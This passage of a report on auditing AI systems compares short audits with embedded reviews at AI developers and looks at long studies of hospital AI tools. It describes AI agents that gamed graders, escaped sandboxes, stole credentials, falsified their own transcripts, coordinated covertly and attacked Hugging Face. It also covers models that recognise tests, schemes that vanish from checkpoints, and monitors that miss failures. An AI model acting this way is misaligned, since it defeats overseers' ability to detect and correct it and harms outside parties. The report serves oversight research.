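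| Transcripts from an automated audit | The agent reads 50 earlier conversations and their summaries | no | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The auditor shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | yes | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looked inside the model. They still needed more access than a chat window gives, since an ordinary user cannot write part of the model's reply or make it write the user's next message. They also relied on a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts at once. Without this helper, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The helper probably improved results partly by letting the agent see many more answers, because what the tools returned did not count toward the 25,000-token limit.

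Tools that gave access to internals helped with some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the success rate was 40.2% without these tools and averaged 46.9% with them. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training. The agent found their behaviours in 22.2% of runs across all tools.

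Whether the agent found a particular behaviour could depend heavily on the tool it used. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With plain chat, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics, it succeeded in 8, because topics such as AI governance showed it where to probe. Using prefilling with a helper model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs without access to internals.

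More evidence did not always help. Agents that could read transcripts from an earlier automated audit questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted flaw. They became better at spotting a model that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) and worse at spotting one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). In another case, the tool's output pointed clearly to programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about code and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. That agent needed a better idea of what to ask more than it needed more evidence, and a second auditor might have supplied one sooner than a longer search would.

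Repeating an audit is one way to get fresh ideas. If a single run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding a behaviour, sixteen independent runs together have a 64% chance. But they also produce 160 guesses, nearly all of them wrong, and in a real audit nobody would know which to believe.

Even well-informed auditors miss some flaws. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model served, even if they knew what activated the loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

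Finding flaws in these experiments was probably easier than in real audits in some ways and harder in others. Planted flaws may be easier to find because a brief extra round of training leaves a small, fairly readable trace in a model. But Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their investigator, and a skilled person or a stronger model might do better. The experiments show that tools, access and the way a flaw was planted can each change the success rate by tens of percentage points, but none compared a short investigation with a long one.

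### A misaligned model that looked aligned

In 2026 Anthropic deliberately produced a model with severe faults that barely showed up in normal tests. AI models learn partly by trial and error, attempting tasks in training environments where a grader, usually a program, rewards good results. Sometimes a model learns to cheat the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 real training environments they knew were open to cheating, to see what might have happened if the company had not worked to prevent reward hacking.

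The model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It attacked one outside target even after describing that target as real. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

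Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, or to act as its developers intended, when a test had no obvious grader or didn't reward misbehaviour. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage, which such tests commonly look for. One of them said it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model was misaligned. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect the severe misalignment, although the same version of the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

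The tests that exposed Hacker-Opus were simulations, and an outside team could have run them within days if it had thought of them. The researchers modelled several on incidents that had already happened, an advantage no auditor had in the spring of 2026. But an auditor who knew that the model had trained on 80 environments where cheating was possible would have had good reason to test what it would do for a high score. That information was in the company's training records, so the auditor would have needed access to them but not a long embedded review.

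The case is weaker evidence than a failed blind audit, because no outside team was asked to examine Hacker-Opus without being told what to expect. A reviewer who read the model's written reasoning during the attacks would also have had a strong clue, since the reasoning included open statements of a desire to please the grader. The standard tests did not create the situations in which that desire led to harm.

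### Behaviour that disappears before release

Auditors who receive only the finished model may also miss behaviour that was visible in earlier checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Drawing on work by Apollo Research, Charnock and colleagues describe how a model might begin to scheme during training, appearing to follow instructions while pursuing another goal. Later it might stop writing down its plans, or learn to phrase them innocently. The final version would then show no sign of scheming, although the tendency remained.

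So far this is more a warning than a record of failed audits, but the evidence does show that relevant behaviour changes during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. OpenAI also reports that checkpoints of several leading models reason about what their grader wants without being prompted to. It considers this reasoning evidence that a model is seeking reward, but a poor measure of how strongly, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them. So if the final version doesn't mention its grader, that doesn't prove it has stopped seeking reward.

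A short audit could include checkpoints from training with little extra effort. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can provide them through the same kind of API as the finished model, and that outsiders can test them while training continues, without delaying a release. If a suspicious behaviour becomes more common and then suddenly disappears, the auditors can ask which training data was used between those checkpoints. A resident team could warn the developer during training, which an audit at the end cannot do.

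### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make an audit misleading because a model that behaves well only in tests will pass. A model may also misbehave in a test because it has recognized that the scenario is not real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing gives 0.5 and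 perfect recognition gives 1.

Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, so models released since then may well do better.

These figures have several sources of error. Which model wrote the "real" transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, because every model rated Claude's text as more realistic than text by others. The researchers devised a correction, but the range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include it. The choice of questions also affected scores, and a set that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

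The study also measured only whether models can identify a test when asked. A model that can do so may never raise the question by itself, and one that does may not change its behaviour. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that would often identify an alignment test correctly, reason about it at length and then choose the misaligned action anyway, so its awareness of the test did not hide the misalignment.

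In other cases, awareness of being tested does make a difference. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. Counting how often a model mentions a test would miss much of this awareness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but there was no clear sign that they were unaware of it.

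Adding more days of the same testing does not solve the problem of models recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the tests, 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing the failure. If it recognises 90%, the chance falls to 26%. Ten times as many tests would make up for this, but only if the ones the model failed to recognise were a random sample. In practice it probably recognises the same kinds of scenario every time. If those include all the scenarios in which it would misbehave, repeating the tests will never expose the failure and will make the auditors more confident in a wrong conclusion.

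More realistic tests are a better remedy, but they require access to deployment resources. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that models work with in actual use. In tests for reward hacking, their measure of how hard it is to tell audit transcripts from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the less realistic tests had not been misleading about this behaviour, though they might be about others.

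Auditors can also measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use. If a model behaves well but easily recognises the scenario as a test, the clean result deserves less weight.

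Logs of real use avoid most of the difficulty, because the model was working for actual users and had less reason to suspect a test. But a model that knows its developer monitors its work might still behave differently when it believes nobody is looking.

### Audits of ordinary deployments

Most organisations that use AI did not build the model, and their audits are quite different. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary.

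An audit of this type can show a large gap between groups, and anyone can compare the published figures. It cannot show whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that ranked every group equally badly would pass. It also would not show that recruiters had begun to reject low-ranked applicants without reading their applications, because that happens after the tool has ranked them. If the vendor updates the tool a week after the audit, the published figures may describe an older version for most of a year.

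Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that covers "high-impact" uses of AI by United States federal agencies. Agencies must test such a system before deployment under conditions that reflect real use, write an assessment of its benefits and risks, and monitor it afterwards for changes. A reviewer who did not work on the assessment must look for gaps in it, but may work for the same agency. Compared with the New York law, these rules cover more kinds of failure and continue after deployment, but they rely less on outsiders.

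Ho and colleagues argue that short-term testing reveals little about how a system performs in practice or how it affects people, and they want evaluation to continue for as long as the system is in use. Some of the methods they recommend do not require resident reviewers, such as pilot tests and randomised trials, in which some offices use the tool and others do not. A trial is a better way to find out whether a tool improves decisions than reading its code or sitting beside its users.

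Many audits of AI also examine too little of the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system. A hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, also includes the software that feeds it scans and the screen on which a doctor reads the result. If that screen cuts off a warning, a test of the model will not reveal the problem. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents for audits that looked at how such parts work together and found 58. About a third concerned healthcare and an eighth hiring. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or described an approach without applying an existing method, so there is little evidence yet on how many failures such audits catch.

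### What a better short audit could correct

A defender of short audits can fairly say that critics compare the weakest short audits with the strongest embedded reviews. SecureBio had four days and a reduced scope. AEF-1 suggests twenty business days, which is five times as long but still a short audit. Auditors who test the whole system can see both the faulty screen and the model behind it. Those who receive checkpoints can look for behaviour that later disappeared, and those with the developer's real tools and code can build tests that a model is less likely to recognise as tests.

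This defence applies less easily to Hacker-Opus. A wider set of scenarios would have exposed it, but auditors have to choose scenarios before they know which ones matter, and no list will be complete. A broader audit is also harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation to the result. A team with a few weeks may test many things without testing any of them enough to be sure of the results.

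Auditors can get better access without a long stay. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that they preferred on-site evaluations for security reasons but considered them unfeasible at the time. A year later, METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic showed that a brief visit could work. Whether such a visit would find what a permanent team finds depends on how much of the work is learning the systems and how much is waiting for them to change.

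## How does an embedded team work, and what have the first ones found?

An embedded team can test a developer's systems, question the people who run them and read the company's records. Charnock and colleagues expect most reviews to need all three sources, because each can reveal errors in the others.

### Systems, staff and records

Reviewers who can use the developer's systems, including its monitoring programs, code, training environments, internal models and sandboxes, do not have to take the developer's description of them on trust. To learn whether anyone would notice an agent copying a password, they can make a test agent copy one and see whether an alert reaches a person, and how soon. Testing the whole chain matters because some faults lie between two systems that each work properly. Live tests can also set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest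 that developers tag the reviewers' traffic so staff can filter out the alerts, but a team testing how staff respond to alerts would have to leave its traffic untagged.

Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as why a colleague exempted one kind of traffic from monitoring, or which alerts the night shift has learned to ignore. Reviewers can learn this from interviews, demonstrations, meetings and the company's messaging channels. Records such as logs, incident reports and the developer's own test results cover far more events than reviewers could watch, but only those that somebody arranged to record.

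A published figure can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure could still be accurate if those tests were a tiny share of all traffic or fell outside the category it described. A reviewer who ran a misbehaving test agent in the same set-up could have seen that it triggered no alert, and an engineer could probably have explained why.

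A success rate for one step also leaves out losses at later steps. Anthropic reports catch rates above 80% for its monitors, but says it has not extensively tested the later steps, in which software summarises flagged cases and people review them. If the monitors caught 80% of cases and the later steps passed on 70% of those, 56% of all cases would reach a decision. Reviewers could measure the loss by following a sample of flagged cases through the later steps.

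An embedded team also has to check what staff say. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish claims made by OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently. Apollo can therefore use an engineer's remark to decide where to look, but it will usually need a log or a test as evidence.

Reviewers can get some of this evidence without being embedded at a developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

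### One inquiry from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer is reading transcripts of an agent that repairs a company's code. In one, the agent reports that all tests pass, but eleven minutes are missing from the middle. The reviewer asks the engineer who maintains the logs. She explains that the log loses its latest entries whenever the agent's container (the sealed-off software environment it runs in) restarts. She thinks this is rare and harmless.

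The reviewer can check both parts of her answer. He draws 500 long runs at random and finds gaps in 30 of them, or 6%. He then checks the code repository, which keeps its own history of changes, to see what happened during the gaps. In four of the 30 runs, the agent switched off a failing test during the gap and then reported success. The monitors could not have detected this because they read only the log.

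The company changes the system so that it immediately copies each log entry to another machine. The reviewer samples 500 new runs and finds no gaps. At the old rate he would have expected about 30, so the repair has clearly helped, and the rule of three puts the remaining rate below 0.6%. Four months later, another team moves the agents to new container software. The reviewer repeats his sample and finds gaps in ten runs, because the new software starts the agent before connecting to the second machine.

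An auditor visiting for two weeks, with the same access to logs, staff and code history, could have found the original fault and come back for the retest. But the resident would probably hear about the new software from the people installing it, while an outside auditor would need someone to remember to tell them. None of the completed embedded reviews lasted long enough to include such a retest.

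### Screening transcripts with a model

The reviewer in this example found his first clue by reading, but people can read only a small part of what AI agents produce. A single agent's transcript can exceed a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers therefore describe the behaviour they are looking for and have a grader check every transcript for it. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of this for deployed models, in which graders calculate totals across large numbers of transcripts and people inspect a smaller sample.

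The sample that people read should include transcripts that the grader did not flag. Suppose a grader screens 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,000. People read 100 of the flagged transcripts at random and confirm failures in 40, so about 400 of the flags are probably correct. They also read 500 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts and find one failure. Scaled up, this suggests that the grader missed about 200 failures and caught about two-thirds of the total.

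But one missed failure in 500 unflagged transcripts is weak evidence. The 95% range for total missed failures is about 5 to 1,100, so the grader's catch rate could be from 27% to 99%. Reading more unflagged transcripts is dull because nearly all of them are harmless, but it would narrow that range far more than checking more flagged ones.

### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

The longest public account of an embedded team at work concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what the agents did.

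OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, so agents given those tasks had no honest way to pass.

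OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. But their sandboxes all fetched software packages through the same internal store, Artifactory, where an agent could see traces of what other agents had requested. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there. More than 50 others found this improvised message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

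The agents quickly worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have produced its own flag without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They divided up the work of getting around this check. Some tried to replace the targets with easier ones, some tried to falsify their transcripts, and others tried to interfere with the scoring. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents with little budget left ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the rest.

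On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part. Many runs ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would have thought the check was on, because the agents assumed it was.

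### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, mainly because they kept asking whether they had seen all the relevant records.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, but it had picked transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell what that search had missed. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the writer of each one in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the agent found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack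 and could trace a quarter of them.

OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators drew another 100 messages. This time the AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of them and linked six more to agents in the set, leaving one unexplained. One miss in 100 is good evidence that agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the messages. But many transcripts were missing some of their contents, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

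| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | unknown |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a little over 90% |

Accounts of the investigation give very different numbers of messages. Charnock and colleagues refer to 1.2 million entries on the board. Wijk and colleagues say most of these were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split up to share. They counted about 63,000 other messages, plus a few thousand more that they could not classify confidently. If each file is counted once, the total is over 70,000.

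GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. AI agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read extracts and checked what they could. OpenAI provided all the model use for free. It was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

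A search can miss a behaviour that investigators don't yet know to look for. An early search for deception, for example, missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A follow-up found some odd cases, including a transcript in which a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST" because another program had replaced the command before it ran. The investigators then wrote a new search for tampering and found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Even this search missed some cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice.

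### What the agents were after

The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have helped them little. They hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show what the scorer checked.

Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI agent labelled every motive it found in their written reasoning, and most of the 100 had several. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, in solutions or earlier runs in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. These two motives can be hard to separate, because an agent might want an earlier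 run in order to study the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the percentages.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, even though the agents were already using a sandbox they had broken into. The search for attempts to warn people found that between three and six agents considered it, but none did.

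When agents wrote about falsifying their transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. This second finding deserves less confidence than the first because it rests on not finding stronger evidence, and the same model had already missed several cases of tampering.

An auditor who read one of these transcripts would have seen an agent cheating on a test. To see that hundreds of agents had divided the work among themselves, the investigators had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. They could do this on a large scale only on the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

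### What the investigators could not establish

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, and the investigators could not query it. They could not rerun the events with one detail changed, for example to see whether an agent with a solvable task would also have joined. They also could not search OpenAI's data stores themselves and had to ask for each dataset. Roughly 10% of the relevant activity was missing, partly because restarts had erased it.

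They also depended heavily on AI assistance that they considered unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have made the act sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

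Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them. They could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat a sample of the work, though OpenAI would have had to let that model read its transcripts.

The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. It also left out events after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. METR expects that an investigation covering both the behaviour and its causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reviewers would have to test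 versions of the model from different points in training, and perhaps retrain some, to trace a behaviour to its origin, which takes longer than reading transcripts.

### Did the extra days matter?

The investigators understood far more after their third visit than after their first. They took one recurring word on the message board for the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent. But it is unclear how much time alone contributed to the improvement, because between the first and third visits the number of transcripts also rose from 80 to about 1,300, and OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the investigators' models could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If they had received everything on the first evening, six consecutive days might have worked as well as three visits over more than two weeks.

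Time did matter in one way, because OpenAI was still investigating the attack and couldn't assemble the fuller set of transcripts right away. A developer that had its transcripts organized could have handed them over at the start, and an embedded team might have arranged access before the attack.

More working hours would have helped too. The investigators didn't have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of their twelve searches of the full set. They also found one of the agents' most ambitious experiments too late to learn how it ended. A larger team might have avoided both problems in the same six days.

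Being on site helped because nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions, including about how the company had put the datasets together. The investigators could also see the evidence there. When they added details to their account after leaving, they sometimes could not check them against the transcript.

In three-week exercises at Anthropic (published in March 2026) and OpenAI (published in October 2026), teams of one or two people found previously unknown weaknesses in internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*. Because the completed embedded reviews were so short, they show the value of access and presence more than the value of length.

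### The reviews now under way

METR's team at Anthropic is the only embedded team without a stated end. Reuters reports that its six members have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their broad assignment covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The lack of access to model design could matter for monitoring. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to test whether a new design gives a model more control over its written reasoning, which would make that reasoning less useful as a warning. METR might still detect such a change in a model's behaviour, but it could not examine the design to find the cause.

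Anthropic offers other evaluators narrower access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI has given its four assessors more specific tasks, all of them concerned with the alignment of its models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. Apollo Research is to have six people there for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will test:

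- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Not all of these claims need a long stay to check. Apollo could check the incentives in past training during a short visit if OpenAI gave it all the existing records. The claim about internal use needs longer because each month adds new activity to search. One clear case could refute that claim, but no search can prove it, and a clean result would not cover what models do after Apollo leaves. A post of 1 October, listed on the same page as Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), argues that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify claims of this kind, and four months, though long for an AI evaluation, is not persistent access.

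METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitors' findings. Because it can compare checkpoints from the whole run, METR can study how a behaviour developed over months without having been there at the time. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

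Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will use its methods to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. If so, the work may improve OpenAI's models while outsiders learn little about how safe they are.

The fourth assessor, Transluce, will work under the programme's general aim of examining alignment and safeguards.

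As of 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report from its resident team at Anthropic. It did include what METR describes as external reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR reported weaknesses at Anthropic in March and now has staff there who can test them again, so the resident team could provide the first evidence on whether repairs last.

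## What have long studies of AI in hospitals and public services found?

Researchers have followed AI tools in workplaces for much longer than any completed embedded review of a developer has lasted. Some sat in on meetings and interviewed staff for months, while others analyzed months of patient records from their desks. Comparing their results helps to separate what researchers learn by being present from what they can learn from records alone, although nobody designed the studies for that purpose.

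### Eleven months in a radiology department

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital from January to November 2019, while they were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI. Most of the 23 managers still worked as radiologists, so they could judge the tools' results as experts.

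One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, one outlined brain tumours, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The other two looked for breast cancer, one in mammograms and the other in ultrasound images. The tools' developers reported high accuracy, mostly as an AUC. This is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989, and the mammogram tool had 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists.

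The hospital then ran its own pilot studies, and all five tools did poorly. When the managers saw the brain-tumour tool's outlines, one of them called the result "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumour. A short local test was enough to show that something was wrong, but working out why took longer.

The managers began to doubt what developers call ground truth, the diagnoses that count as correct when someone trains or scores a tool. For three of the five tools, these were radiologists' opinions, and the hospital's own pilots relied mostly on such opinions for all five. When the managers displayed one of their own tumour labels, they found patchy areas and could not agree on how they would have drawn it. Radiologists who judged bone age used different reference atlases. In ordinary practice, radiologists regard skipping a patient's earlier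 images as malpractice, but the experts who labelled cases for the mammogram tool worked without them because the developers wanted to give people and software the same information.

Unreliable labels limit what an accuracy test can show. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. Suppose that 15% of the labels for a yes-or-no diagnosis are wrong, and that a tool's answer matches the label in 90% of cases. The tool is right 95% of the time if all the mismatches fall on wrong labels, but only 75% if they all fall on correct ones. Testing more cases with equally unreliable labels would not narrow that range.

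Three of the tools went forward anyway. The managers thought their current method for measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it, and they took a similar view of their method for assessing bone age. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the images, so some false alarms were tolerable. The two breast tools stalled because nobody could say what benefit would justify the risk of errors. These decisions depended on how the hospital meant to use each tool, which an accuracy score does not measure.

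A short audit could have found the weak labels. An auditor might ask three radiologists to label the same 100 scans separately and count how often they disagree, which would take days. Checking labels against what later happened to patients takes longer if nobody has kept the records. One manager said it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result for breast cancer was wrong. But the auditor would first have to think of questioning the labels, and the managers, who were experts, trusted them until the pilots failed.

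The managers made these discoveries, and the researchers recorded how. The study is therefore better evidence for long evaluations by the people who will use a tool than for long stays by outsiders.

### The work around a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat more successfully if they recognise it early. Duke University's hospital developed Sepsis Watch to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis in its emergency department. The system was meant to improve on simpler pop-up alerts, which staff had learned to dismiss, according to the press article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

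In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins describe what it took to make the new system usable. Their study lasted two years, according to PS News (2023). The system disrupted how staff shared information and who could tell whom what to do. Rapid response nurses did most of the work of repairing these disruptions. They had to bring patients' risk scores to doctors who ranked above them, and to choose their words so that the doctors would listen. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work.

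No accuracy test of Sepsis Watch would have revealed the work nurses did to take its scores to doctors. Another hospital could install the same model, measure the same accuracy and still benefit less if nobody there had the time or standing to do that work. Finding this out need not take two years, because the nurses knew about the work and a week of interviews might have revealed much of it. A longer stay could show whether the extra work faded as people got used to the system or became a permanent part of the job.

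Staff don't always reveal how they use a tool. Lebovitz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pachidi and colleagues of salespeople who kept relying on their own expertise and used a new predictive tool only for show. This pretend use still produced data that trained the model further and made it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off the entire sales staff. An auditor with complete logs would have seen the salespeople using the tool, but would have had to watch them work or earn enough trust to be told that they were ignoring its advice.

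Other problems appear almost immediately. Google put a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease into clinics in Thailand after it had reached 90% accuracy. *AI Can Help Patients* recounts that the tool rejected more than 20% of patients' images there because of problems such as variable lighting. A test on carefully chosen images would miss this, but someone spending a morning in a clinic would probably notice it. If each image has a 20% chance of being rejected, the chance of seeing no rejections in 20 images is about 1%.

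### A failure that records exposed

Researchers found one of the largest failures of a hospital AI tool by checking patient records, without observing staff. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's predictions against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

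Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Choosing 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did only a little better than chance. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.77 to 0.83. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that only 7% of the sepsis patients were people whom the model identified and a clinician had missed.

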